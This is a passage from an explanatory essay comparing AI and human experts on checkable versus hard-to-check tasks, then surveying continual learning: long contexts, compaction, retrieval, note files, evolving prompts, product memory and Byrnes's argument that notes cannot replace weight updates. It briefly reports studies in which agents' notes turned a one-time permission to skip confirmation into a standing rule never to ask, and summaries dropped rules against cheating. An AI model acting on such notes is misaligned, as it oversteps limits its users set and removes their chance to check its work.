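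The experts were still better at one thing, telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest of them measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment and ignored any smaller improvement, which Fable 5.1 rarely did. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for methods with a component that was not in the literature. They found none in 540 of the models' submissions, but they also found none in the human submissions, most of which combined known methods. Forty hours on one chip may therefore be too little for anyone to invent something new.

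All eight tasks are easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them to see how much easy scoring mattered. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. This is still the closest thing available to a direct experiment on checkability, and it suggests that models are roughly half as efficient without a clear measure of success.

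### Comparisons where checks are weak

People still did better than models on a test of judgement that has no automatic check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5, the best model in August 2026, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would score 77%.

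With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. The test also favours people. The researchers discussed their disagreements without the model and revised their scores before the final comparison, and Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly about.

Most comparisons in other professions are about a year old or more, so they probably understate what current systems can do:

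- **Forecasting.** In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench, a running test of predictions about real events, had an average squared error of 0.101. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records, had 0.081. The model's error was thus about 25% larger.
- **Law and management.** OpenAI's GDPval test asks professionals to compare a model's work with an experienced colleague's without knowing which is which. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers and several kinds of manager. The best model won or tied in 48% of comparisons in September 2025, and a newer one did so in 71% that December.
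- **Medicine.** On HealthBench, doctors could improve on answers that models had written in September 2024, but not on those from April 2025.
- **Fiction.** Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked trained writers and AI models to imitate well-known authors. In 2025, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only instructions and examples to work from. They preferred the AI versions after the models had been fine-tuned on an author's complete works.

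The human standard differs greatly between these tests. Superforecasters are close to the top of the human range, but GDPval uses experienced professionals, who may be well below it. A 71% rate of wins and ties against them doesn't establish that a model is better than the best lawyer in a field. The tests also reward different things. *DesignTaste* (2026) compares AI-generated designs with award-winning ones and scores them on five qualities listed in its judge's instructions, so, like any rubric, it misses qualities that aren't listed.

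### Checkability or data supply

The supply of expert data does not explain this record very well. If it were the main factor, AI should have excelled at fiction before mathematics, because high-quality mathematical text is scarce and published fiction is far more plentiful. Instead, AI has most clearly surpassed the best people in mathematics, while models needed special training to write fiction that pleased expert readers.

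How easily results can be checked fits the pattern better. AI's lead is largest in games and mathematics, where a program can easily check the result, and it is smaller but still clear in machine-learning experiments that can be scored quickly. AI was behind in judging research proposals. Forecasting is in between, since forecasts can be checked definitively, but only after weeks or months.

GDPval is an exception to this pattern, since it has no automatic check and its best score still rose by 23 points in three months. Weak checks evidently don't prevent fast progress up to the level of an experienced professional. The fiction experiment also suggests that data supply matters more when no check can replace the data. So premise D3, that nothing affordable can replace expert data, looks false for games and mathematics but remains plausible for excellence in fields like fiction and research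 strategy.

Tests in those fields can't yet establish whether there is a plateau. On TASTE, a model that judged proposals better than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. A fairer test would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and see which produced more useful results, but this could take years and would cost far more than asking for opinions.

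## What continual learning is and how it differs from notes and long contexts

The memory argument is about what a model can gain from experience after its release. Patel and others think models lack continual learning, while AI companies advertise agents that improve as they work. Both can be right, because people use "continual learning" in several ways.

### Definitions

Under the broadest definition, a system learns continually if its experience in use lastingly changes what it does later. The change may be in its weights, a file of notes, or the software around the model. Most people also expect the change to be an improvement. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability "to keep improving throughout its existence".

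Most research used to work with a narrower definition, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe in a survey of the field. A model meets a series of tasks, and by the time it trains on task $k$ it has little or no access to the data from earlier ones. The aim is to keep its total expected loss low on everything so far:

$$\sum_{i \le k} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_i}\big[L_i\big]$$

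Here $D_i$ is the data for task $i$ and $L_i$ is the loss on it. This version assumes that learning happens in a training stage before release, that the weights store the result, and that gradient descent updates them. Hou and colleagues drop all three assumptions, so an agent that writes its own collection of skills also counts as learning.

In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), Berkeley researcher Parth Asawa defines continual learning by performance, as "sample-efficient online learning that is stable over long horizons". Under this definition, any mechanism counts if it learns quickly and retains what it learned.

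The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defines continual learning more strictly. His central examples are the human brain and programs like AlphaZero, which went from random play to expert play. He requires continual learning to produce new ways of understanding things as well as new information. Its capacity must be open-ended, so that each advance can support the next. The learner must also be able to discover things nobody has shown it, as a program can master a computer game without ever watching a good player. An assistant that remembers a client's address meets the broad definition of continual learning but none of Byrnes's requirements.

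Whether several common claims are right depends on what the speaker means by continual learning. "Released models cannot learn continually" is true if learning means changing the weights, but false under the broad definition. "Longer context windows will solve continual learning" is reasonable if the goal is to keep track of a six-month project, but much more doubtful if the goal is to develop a new branch of science.

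Premise M3 is that notes and context cannot do what changed weights do. If continual learning means changed weights, notes fail by definition, even if a system with notes does equally good work. The broad definition leaves open whether such a system does worse work, so it is better for testing the memory argument. Byrnes thinks notes also fail in practice, because new understanding has to be in the weights.

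### What continual learning is not

A continual learner may need a very large number of examples to learn something. If an AI legal assistant needs 10,000 corrections to learn how one firm drafts its contracts, and lawyers correct it 20 times a day, learning will take 500 working days, or about two years. In-context learning may need only a few examples, but the model does not retain what it learned once the context is gone.

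Generalisation is the ability to handle cases unlike those a system has learned from. A frozen model may solve a problem that nobody has posed before without learning anything from it. Another system might store every request it receives but improve only on repeated ones. An experienced worker does better than either by using old cases to handle new ones.

Remembering facts is not enough either. An assistant that can recall a customer's complaint from March has learned something about complaints only if it handles the next one better. Asawa therefore runs each system through a sequence of related tasks twice, once normally and once with its memory wiped before every task. The gain on task $t$ is the difference in score:

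$$\text{gain}_t = R_t^{\text{normal}} - R_t^{\text{wiped}}$$

Comparing a system's normal score with its score after its memory is wiped shows how much it has learned from doing a job. A system that scores 80 normally and 79 without its memory has learned far less than one that scores 60 and 40, even though it is better at the job. In one of Asawa's tests, an agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database and should need fewer searches as it learns how the tables are related. Partway through, the columns change, and the agent has to work out which of the things it learned still apply. A series of ordinary test questions would not measure this kind of learning, because nothing in one question helps with the next.

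Periodic retraining on user data is closer to continual learning than notes or long contexts are. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes a hypothetical in which Anthropic trains a new model every month on successful coding sessions. This would improve the model's general knowledge of programming, but the current state of a particular user's project would still exist only in the context window. This objection is convincing for monthly retraining but weaker for a system like Cursor Tab, which its developers can update within hours.

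### Three hard cases

A woman with severe amnesia could write down everything important and read her notebook each morning. She would then keep her appointments and avoid the restaurant that once made her ill. On the broad definition, she and the notebook together learn continually. She would find it much harder to become a chess master this way, because she would have to rebuild her understanding of the game from the notebook every time she played.

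A frozen model with notes is in a similar position, although it reads much faster than she does. She may also still be able to improve at a skill through practice she doesn't remember, which a frozen model can't do. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient with amnesia, improved over three days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising.

An accounting firm can improve even if nobody stays for more than two years, because each accountant who leaves adds a page to the manual about mistakes to avoid. Writing can therefore carry skill from one worker to another, which is encouraging for notes. But new accountants spend months turning the manual into habits, and only then can they improve it. A model whose weights are frozen starts every session like a new employee. If a few hours of fast reading can replace those months, the firm's method should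 work for models too. Otherwise, the manual will probably stop improving once it contains all that a newcomer can understand on the first day.

Each model in a series of releases may learn from how people used the last one, even though no model changes while people are using it. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and stored memories to improve its models, so a correction that someone makes in March could affect a model released in the autumn. This process might even satisfy Byrnes, since the weights change from one release to the next. But it is a slow replacement for learning on the job, and it combines the lessons of millions of users in one model. OpenAI also states that it does not train on content from its Team and Enterprise customers, whose internal procedures are what a new employee would have to learn.

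### Why released models stay frozen

Keeping the weights fixed after release, as premise M2 describes, means that everybody can use the same copy that the developers tested. It also saves storage. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so a complete separate version for each of a million customers would take up a million terabytes.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* calls the boundary between a language model's context and its weights artificial. In a brain, changes in the connections between cells can last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime. A language model has very little between the temporary text in its context and its lasting weights.

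Developers have several ways to keep experience outside the weights:

| Method | What it stores | Who or what selects it | When it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context window | The full text of a session | Nobody, until the window fills | At every step |
| Automatic summary | A short account of earlier work | Usually the model, before it knows what it will need | At every step after the summary |
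| Retrieval | Documents and records of past sessions | A similarity search | When a request resembles the stored text |
| Notes and skill files | Facts, preferences, instructions, programs | The model or the user | At the start of a session, or when the model opens the file |
| Evolving prompt | Instructions drawn from earlier attempts | The model, guided by scores or other feedback | On every new task |

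### Long context windows

The simplest method is to keep all the earlier text in the context, which gives the model access to the exact words. The main demand on computing resources comes from attention, which in standard designs compares each token with all the earlier ones. That makes roughly $n^2/2$ comparisons for $n$ tokens, so twice as much text needs about four times the resources. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the same rule.

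Memory is expensive too. Take a model with 80 attention layers that keeps two lists of 1,024 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number. Each token then takes up

$$2 \times 80 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

and a million tokens take up about 328 gigabytes, for a single conversation. Even so, a large window holds only a short career. One run of a long coding task can produce several hundred thousand tokens, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. At 300,000 tokens a day, a window of two million is full in a week.

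Accuracy usually starts to fall long before that. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and every one did worse on the longer text. GLM 4.5 Air, for example, invented answers 3% of the time at the shorter length and 12% at the longer. On *CorpusQA* (2026), a test that requires analysing whole collections of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 with 128,000 tokens and 51 with a million.

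Attention itself may be part of the reason. Each attention step divides a fixed total among all the tokens it can draw on. If one relevant token has a score $s$ points above $n-1$ equally irrelevant ones, its share is

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}$$

With $s = 10$, the relevant token gets 69% of the total attention among 10,000 tokens but only 2% among a million. Real models have many attention layers and can learn to compensate, so this calculation is more useful for explaining the difficulty than for predicting the size of the loss.

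Newer models still have this problem. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy as the text grew, and made least use of evidence near the middle, in contexts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. For stronger models, task difficulty seems to matter more than length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested a set of models that included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Several of them did quite well on simple tasks with 128,000 tokens or more, but scores collapsed as the tasks got harder. Finding one sentence in a long record is therefore a poor test of whether a model can use months of experience.

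Developers can also keep the context window from filling as quickly. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes software that deletes old material by fixed rules, and tools that let a model process a large file by running a program, so that only the result enters the context.

### Automatic summaries

When the window is nearly full, most agents replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. It usually works like this:

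1. After each turn, the software counts the tokens in the context.
2. At a set limit, often 90% to 95% of the window, it asks the model to summarise the work so far.
3. It starts a new context that contains the standing instructions, the summary, and a request to continue.
4. When the new context fills up, the model summarises again, working partly from the previous summary.

The coding agents Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI summarize their context when it reaches a token limit, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). The model can discard something it later needs, because it has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that each later summary can lose more information but can't recover what is already gone. If an item has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

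Salle and colleagues measured what agents' summaries lost on tasks that involved rebuilding an existing program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out nearly two, even though the agents had instructions to preserve such constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

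Summaries of 44 real coding sessions showed a similar pattern, losing 6% of users' requirements for the product but 36% of their instructions about how to work. The agent can often recover a forgotten requirement from the code, but an instruction such as "ask me before changing the database" may exist only in the conversation. Scores on the long tasks barely changed for the two models with million-token windows because their work was also saved on disk.

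Summaries can also lose a decision. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding agent whose user wanted to copy text from the screen without picking up stray line breaks. The agent, a small model called Qwen3.8-27B, had found a way to clean the text as the user copied it, and had settled on this in its private reasoning. The window filled before it had built anything. Woolford and Suzuki saved the session at that moment and restarted it many times:

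- With no compaction, the agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs.
- After an ordinary summary, it did so in 13 of 35.
- With a method that kept the user's messages and the agent's own visible prose word for word, it did so in 24 of 35.

In most of the runs that changed course, the agent wrongly concluded that its original plan was impossible. When GPT-6.1 Terra took over the same session, it abandoned the plan in all 20 runs that used ordinary summaries. Each summary had described the work as a finished investigation that had found no solution.

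Woolford and Suzuki chose this one session because the plan had already been lost in it once, so the figures don't show how common such losses are. This kind of loss still matters for M1 because an experienced worker's advantage over a newcomer consists largely of knowing which decisions were made and why, and a fluent summary can misreport both.

### Retrieval

Retrieval leaves the full record outside the window and fetches parts of it. The software cuts documents or old conversations into passages, and a neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with a new request $q$ and compares it with each stored passage $d$:

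$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

The passages most similar to the request go into the context. The store can be enormous, since the model reads only a few passages at a time, and nobody has to predict what will matter. But similarity is only a rough guide to usefulness. Suppose a lawyer once noted that a certain client always understates deadlines. A request to draft that client's lease has little in common with the note, so the search may miss it.

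The opposite error is to use a memory that looks similar to the task but has no bearing on it. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that this was one of the main reasons coding agents failed with memories on tasks they had solved without them.

Even when a search finds the right text, the model may not use it. In the hardest tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the correct, up-to-date value in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. If a search finds the right passage 90% of the time and the model uses it as often as in those tests, the stored lesson affects about half of the cases where it should.

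### Notes and skill files

A model can also write its own notes. Coding agents often keep a file of a project's commands, conventions and known problems, and read it at the start of each session. A skill file contains instructions, and sometimes ready-made programs, for a recurring job such as preparing a monthly report. Usually only a short description of the skill file stays in the context, and the model opens the full file when it needs to do the job.

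Good notes are hard to write because they must record when a lesson applies. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), five models received instructions that applied to a single task and then wrote notes for later. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the notes stated the instruction as a standing rule. For example, an agent allowed to skip one confirmation could record that it never needed to ask for confirmation.

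Correct notes can also go out of date. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, let agents use a tool successfully and then changed it without warning. In a task list, for example, 4 became the highest priority instead of 1, and the documentation gave only the range of numbers. Agents with no experience of the tool succeeded 63% of the time. Experience of the current version raised this to 100%, and experience of the old version lowered it to 23%. In another test, the tool's definition showed changes to field names or structure, but agents with outdated experience still succeeded only 49% of the time. The problem occurred whether the experience was stored in conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes or skill files.

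That doesn't count against notes in particular, because people also cling to old habits, and a model with updated weights might too. A bad note is at least easy to find and delete. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each lesson to the record of the attempt it came from, so that the agent can check and revise it. Agents with linked notes scored 10.7 points higher on average than agents with no memory. Bad lessons still worsened results on 4.5% of tasks, compared with 6.5% when the notes had no links.

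Chat assistants keep notes about their users and often put all the notes into the context at the start of a conversation, whatever its subject. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions accompanied by about ten memories, some of them irrelevant to the question. Irrelevant memories distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases. For instance, a user's school history might affect an answer about a medical symptom. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions likely to cause this problem, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower.

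### Prompts that improve with use

GEPA and ACE make the rewriting of instructions more systematic. Both treat the text given to the model as the thing to be trained and leave the weights alone. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a simple prompt and a set of tasks that a program can score, and then repeat these steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool and run it on a few tasks.
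2. Collect the model's reasoning, its score, and any written feedback, such as error messages.
3. Ask a model to work out what went wrong and revise the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same tasks. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and test it on a separate set of tasks.

GEPA is unusual in how it chooses a prompt in step 1. It finds the best prompts for each task, removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and picks among the rest in proportion to how many tasks each is best at. If one prompt leads on seven tasks and another on three, GEPA picks the second 30% of the time, even if its average is much lower. By contrast, always revising the prompt with the best average could discard one that had solved a difficult part of the problem.

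GEPA keeps only revisions that score higher, so it needs a reliable way to score results, just as reinforcement learning does. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of how to judge a business strategy or a research plan.

ACE is designed to accumulate detailed advice. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of an earlier method that rewrote all its notes after every task. At one point the notes contained 18,282 tokens, and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes.

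ACE avoids complete rewrites by dividing the work among three roles, which the same model can play. A generator attempts the task and marks which existing notes helped or misled it. A reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns them into short, separate entries. An ordinary program then adds the entries to the collection, updates counts of how often each has helped or done harm, and removes near-duplicates. No single step can erase everything, but the collection keeps growing, so it eventually has the same limits as any other long context.

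### Memory in current products

The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude's agents store and revise information outside the model's weights, so they count as continual learning on the broad definition, and M2 still holds. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT, which are details that a user explicitly asks it to keep. ChatGPT can also draw on past conversations, though OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* warns that it does not remember every detail.

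In ChatGPT, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" selects memories from past chats without being asked. OpenAI released an improved version in 2026. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in the company's internal tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and accuracy as time passes rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. According to The Decoder, users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, correct it, or mark an entry "Don't mention this again". Changing a model's weights would not easily give users this control.

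Anthropic gave the same name, dreaming, to a feature of Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents on longer tasks. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns, and decides what to keep. It was then a research preview that extended the service's existing memory feature. As evidence of benefit, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* includes a customer's statement that checking documents became 30% faster once its agents could remember common problems. The testimonial doesn't show how much of the speedup came from recalling known problems and how much from getting better at finding new ones.

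## The argument that notes cannot replace learning

Premise M3 is that even excellent notes and a very long context window cannot do what changed weights do. Better software might stop a summary from dropping an instruction, and a better model might write notes that record when a lesson applies, but neither improvement would refute the premise. Patel gave the best-known illustration of it, and Byrnes has since tried to explain why it should be true.

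### The saxophone lesson

Patel's June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns by playing, listening to the result and adjusting. In Patel's analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised, and fails, and the teacher slightly improves the notes for the student after that. Patel thinks that no child would learn this way, however good the notes became, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

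The example works partly because breath and lip control are hard to put into words. It also assumes that every new student is a beginner, whereas a model starts each session with something closer to a professional's training. A professional saxophonist who reads that tonight's bandleader hates long solos will play a better concert. The analogy is therefore more convincing for a skill the model lacks than for facts about a particular job.

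Patel also reports that when he writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them its suggestions become good. That improvement disappears when the session ends. He says that Claude Code, a coding assistant, would often undo an optimisation he had worked hard on with it, because the session had since been summarised and the summary left out the reason for the optimisation.

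The model's weights were frozen throughout both episodes, so whatever it learned about Patel's style came from the context window. The trouble began when the text was no longer in that window. The episodes are good examples of what summaries lost in mid-2025, but they are not evidence that a model cannot learn anything subtle from context. If anything, the essay-writing example suggests that it can.

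### Byrnes's argument

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that the problem goes deeper than bad summaries. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Serious learning is a long series of weight changes, each building on earlier ones.
2. A frozen model that imitates a learner has to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from the text in front of it.
3. A network with a fixed number of layers can reproduce a few such changes this way, but not millions.
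4. So a frozen model cannot get from its context what a learner gets from long experience.

Byrnes's main example is the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Suppose a transformer, the usual design for a language model, trains on a record of this program learning Breakout over a million steps. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it keep playing. The original program would keep improving and might discover strategies absent from the record. Byrnes expects the transformer would not, even if its context window could hold ten million moves.

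With unlimited computing power, an imitator could search every possible program for the learning algorithm that produced the record. Real training searches only the possible weights of one network, so it finds the closest match that network can compute. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to know what a million weight updates would do is to carry them out, and a system that does this is learning rather than imitating a learner.

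Some researchers believe they have already trained transformers to imitate learning. Their method, algorithm distillation, trains a model on records of other programs as they learn, and the model then seems to improve at a task within its context window. Byrnes objects that a person who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game opponent may then need only two, because they have learned about the opponent, not how to learn. A fairer test would use records that stop before the original program masters the game and check whether the model gets further than the program had. Byrnes did not find such a result in the papers he examined. One of his critics trained a small recurrent network to imitate a rule for choosing between slot machines, and it continued to learn for 100 rounds after training on only 50. But that rule requires tracking little more than a count and an average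 for each machine.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes imagines removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text. The model is then given the best textbooks on the subject in its context window and unlimited room for written reasoning. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, or extend the field.

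The concepts build on one another. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, so a reader who does not know what a matrix does to a direction cannot understand the definition. For each new token, a frozen model must interpret the relevant text with unchanged weights. In Byrnes's view, it must therefore work out matrices, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors within the layers of one pass, and start again for the next token.

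A student with the same books would spend weeks reading them, and her brain would change until she could read the chapter on eigenvectors easily. Byrnes adds that if she could send her notebook back to her earlier self, the earlier self would still need those weeks, which is why owning mathematics books does not make anyone a mathematician. He does not think the model would benefit from having the papers of Arthur Cayley, who developed the theory of matrices in the 1800s.

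Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes proposed it. He offered indirect evidence: AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, models struggle most with unusual private software whose parts depend on one another, and mathematicians had not seen models produce useful new concepts. The spending is weak evidence, since companies would also want more data if learning from context worked well but was expensive. The claim about mathematicians was reasonable at the time, but it is now outdated and needs a separate look.

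### Layers, tokens and serial steps

The technical point behind the thought experiment concerns how many steps can follow one another inside a transformer. Let $h_t^{(l)}$ be the list of numbers that layer $l$ produces at token $t$. Then

$$h_t^{(l)} = f_l\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(l-1)}\big)$$

Within a single pass, each layer uses the results of the layer below, at the same token and all earlier ones, and no results move down to lower layers. If a model first works something out at layer 60, later tokens can use that result only from layer 61 upwards. A model with 80 layers can therefore perform at most 80 sequential steps of reasoning in one pass, however long the context is.

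Research on in-context learning shows what a layer can do with its one link. Suppose a learner starts with its weights at zero and sees examples $(x_i, y_i)$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, changes its prediction for a new input $x$ to

$$\eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

This is a sum of the known answers, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one, and a simplified attention layer can compute exactly that. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues pointed out the equivalence in 2022. For example, let the rule be $y = 2x$, the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, and $\eta = 0.1$. For $x = 3$, one layer predicts 3, two layers predict 4.5 and three predict 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6. Eighty layers are more than enough for this problem, but not for one that takes a million steps. Byrnes accepts both points. He thinks that future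 models might match what a group of human geniuses could learn in a minute, though not in a century.

Written reasoning lets a model take more serial steps than a single pass allows. When the model samples a token, a result from the top layer becomes part of the text, and the bottom layer can take it as input on the next pass. After 10,000 tokens, an 80-layer model could have followed a chain of up to 800,000 steps.

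However, very little information gets through at each of these restarts. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, one token carries at most

$$\log_2 200{,}000 \approx 17.6 \text{ bits}$$

A layer that produces 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each outputs 131,072 bits, over 7,000 times as much as one token can carry. Together, 10,000 tokens can carry only 22 kilobytes.

This suggests that the number of steps is not the main obstacle in Byrnes's Atari example. If each layer could perform one update, a million updates would need only 12,500 passes. Carrying the results forward would be far harder, because writing out a learner with a million weights, at 16 bits each, would take about 900,000 tokens, and doing so after every update would take about 900 billion. A frozen model therefore has no practical way to imitate that learner weight by weight. It would have to write something much shorter that was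 nearly as useful, and most of the disagreement with Byrnes is about whether it could.

### Replies to Byrnes

His critics point out that a model can choose what to write. Suppose its upper layers derive the idea that a matrix is a way of moving every point in space at once. The model can write this down, and its early layers can then extract the idea from that sentence much faster than from the original chapter. By the end of the sentence, the model may have stored a compact representation of what a matrix is, which it can use in the next step.

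Byrnes answers that the textbook probably contained that sentence already. The model's reasoning only adds more text, in effect making the textbook longer, and he doubts that any textbook could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a reader who knew no linear algebra.

A related reply treats the key-value cache as a set of temporary weights, with good mathematical reason. An ordinary two-layer network computes a sum of the form $\sum_i \sigma(w_i \cdot h)\,u_i$, where training has fixed the weights $w_i$ and $u_i$. Attention computes $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ depends on how well the current token matches a stored key $k_i$. The stored keys and values play much the same role as the trained weights, but they come from the text. Reading a chapter therefore changes the function that the model applies to the next sentence, even though the trained weights stay the same.

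The problem with this reply is the location of the useful entries in the network. The cache for a given layer contains only what the layers below it have computed, and at the first layer it holds little more than each token's identity and position. An entry that captures what an eigenvector is will probably be high in the network, with few layers left to build on it. Feeding the last layer's output back into the first layer at the next token would remove much of this difficulty without changing any weights. Byrnes accepts that a network with a big enough running memory could in principle imitate a learning algorithm, but he doubts that training would ever find the right settings. His argument is therefore partly about the standard transformer and less about notes in general.

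Critics also say that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, to notice when it has not understood one, and to try another. For example, a model could produce fifty explanations of a concept and keep the one that led to correct answers. Byrnes thinks this runs into the same limit, because reinforcement learning changes which passes the model makes but not how much one pass can do. The critics concede that the process might be messy and very inefficient, but add that human progress in linear algebra was inefficient too.

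The most important reply in practice is that most work needs few new concepts. Statistics, software engineering and machine learning already have well-developed vocabularies, which models learn in pretraining. Byrnes largely agrees. He thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code could do a typical eight-hour programming task without learning anything, by combining familiar ideas in a new way. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took a similar view in replying to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thought something other than the inability to learn on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks, although that inability might well be the limit on Patel's podcast work.

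This greatly narrows the disagreement between the two sides. If Byrnes is right, M3 holds for inventing a new field, and perhaps for understanding one that someone else has just invented. His argument gives no reason to think notes would be inadequate for an accountant, or even for most researchers.

### The case that notes are enough

Supporters of "prosaic" continual learning think notes will be enough for most practical purposes, without a breakthrough in updating weights. After every task, a model would write a few short memories that always stay in its context, such as a company's preference for communicating in German. It would also write longer documentation that it can open when needed.

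A model's notes fill its context window slowly. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the model keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half will last 50 days. If it can compress each day's lessons into 1,000 tokens, that half will last 500 days. By then the developer will have released a better model, which can inherit the notes, shorten them and continue the work. The notes preserve what is particular to the job, and ordinary training between releases improves the model's general ability.

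On this view, the comparison with people is misleading because people have a small working memory. Someone who can keep about ten things in mind has to move the rest into long-term memory to do anything complicated. A model can hold a million tokens in its context and read a document in roughly the time a person takes to remember something, so it may not need to do the same.

The proposal also explains why current notes are often poor. To write a good note, a model has to distinguish what it learned in the session from what was already in its weights, and predict how a fresh copy of itself will interpret the note. Developers could train this directly by having the model finish a task and write notes, giving the notes to a new copy, and rewarding the first copy for how well the second one does. In one suggested mixture, the second task would be similar to the first about 89% of the time and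 quite different 10% of the time, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. A small penalty for length would keep the notes short. This particular method was untested when it was proposed.

Critics of the proposal reply that long-term memory does more than store things, because an expert's knowledge affects what she notices, whereas a note helps only if something brings it to mind. This objection has some force when a lawyer never thinks to look up a client's odd habits, but less when the relevant memories are already in the context window. Supporters of notes also concede that a model can store a great deal without getting better at reasoning, and that better reasoning has to wait for the next release. That may be too late for a project that needs one conceptual advance in week three and another that builds on it in week six.

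### Tests on unfamiliar material

Researchers have repeatedly tried a test close to Byrnes's experiment, in which a model learns a language from a grammar book. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a Kalamang grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. On a scale that measures overlap with a correct translation, the best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The following year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

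Seth Aycock and colleagues later separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. The models were matching patterns more than applying the grammar, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that a frozen model can learn a substantial skill from a book. Kalamang has verbs, pronouns and word order, as other languages do, so learning it mostly requires new facts rather than new kinds of concept.

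CL-bench, from early 2026, tests the argument more directly. Shihan Dou and colleagues had specialists write 500 contexts containing material that models would not have seen in training, such as invented legal systems, new procedures, and data from which the model had to work out a law. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks with the material in its context and under 1% without it. The model did learn from the text, but usually not well enough to solve the task. The scoring was strict, as each task had about 17 criteria and the answer had to meet all of them. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would solve about 24% of the tasks. The models are also about a year old, and scores on other reasoning tests have risen sharply since then.

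Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on English text from before 1931, which contained nothing about digital computers. They then showed it example Python programs and asked it to write new ones. It did far worse than a comparable model trained on modern web pages, and most of its correct programs were single lines or slight changes to an example. For instance, given a program that encoded a message by shifting its letters, it produced the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

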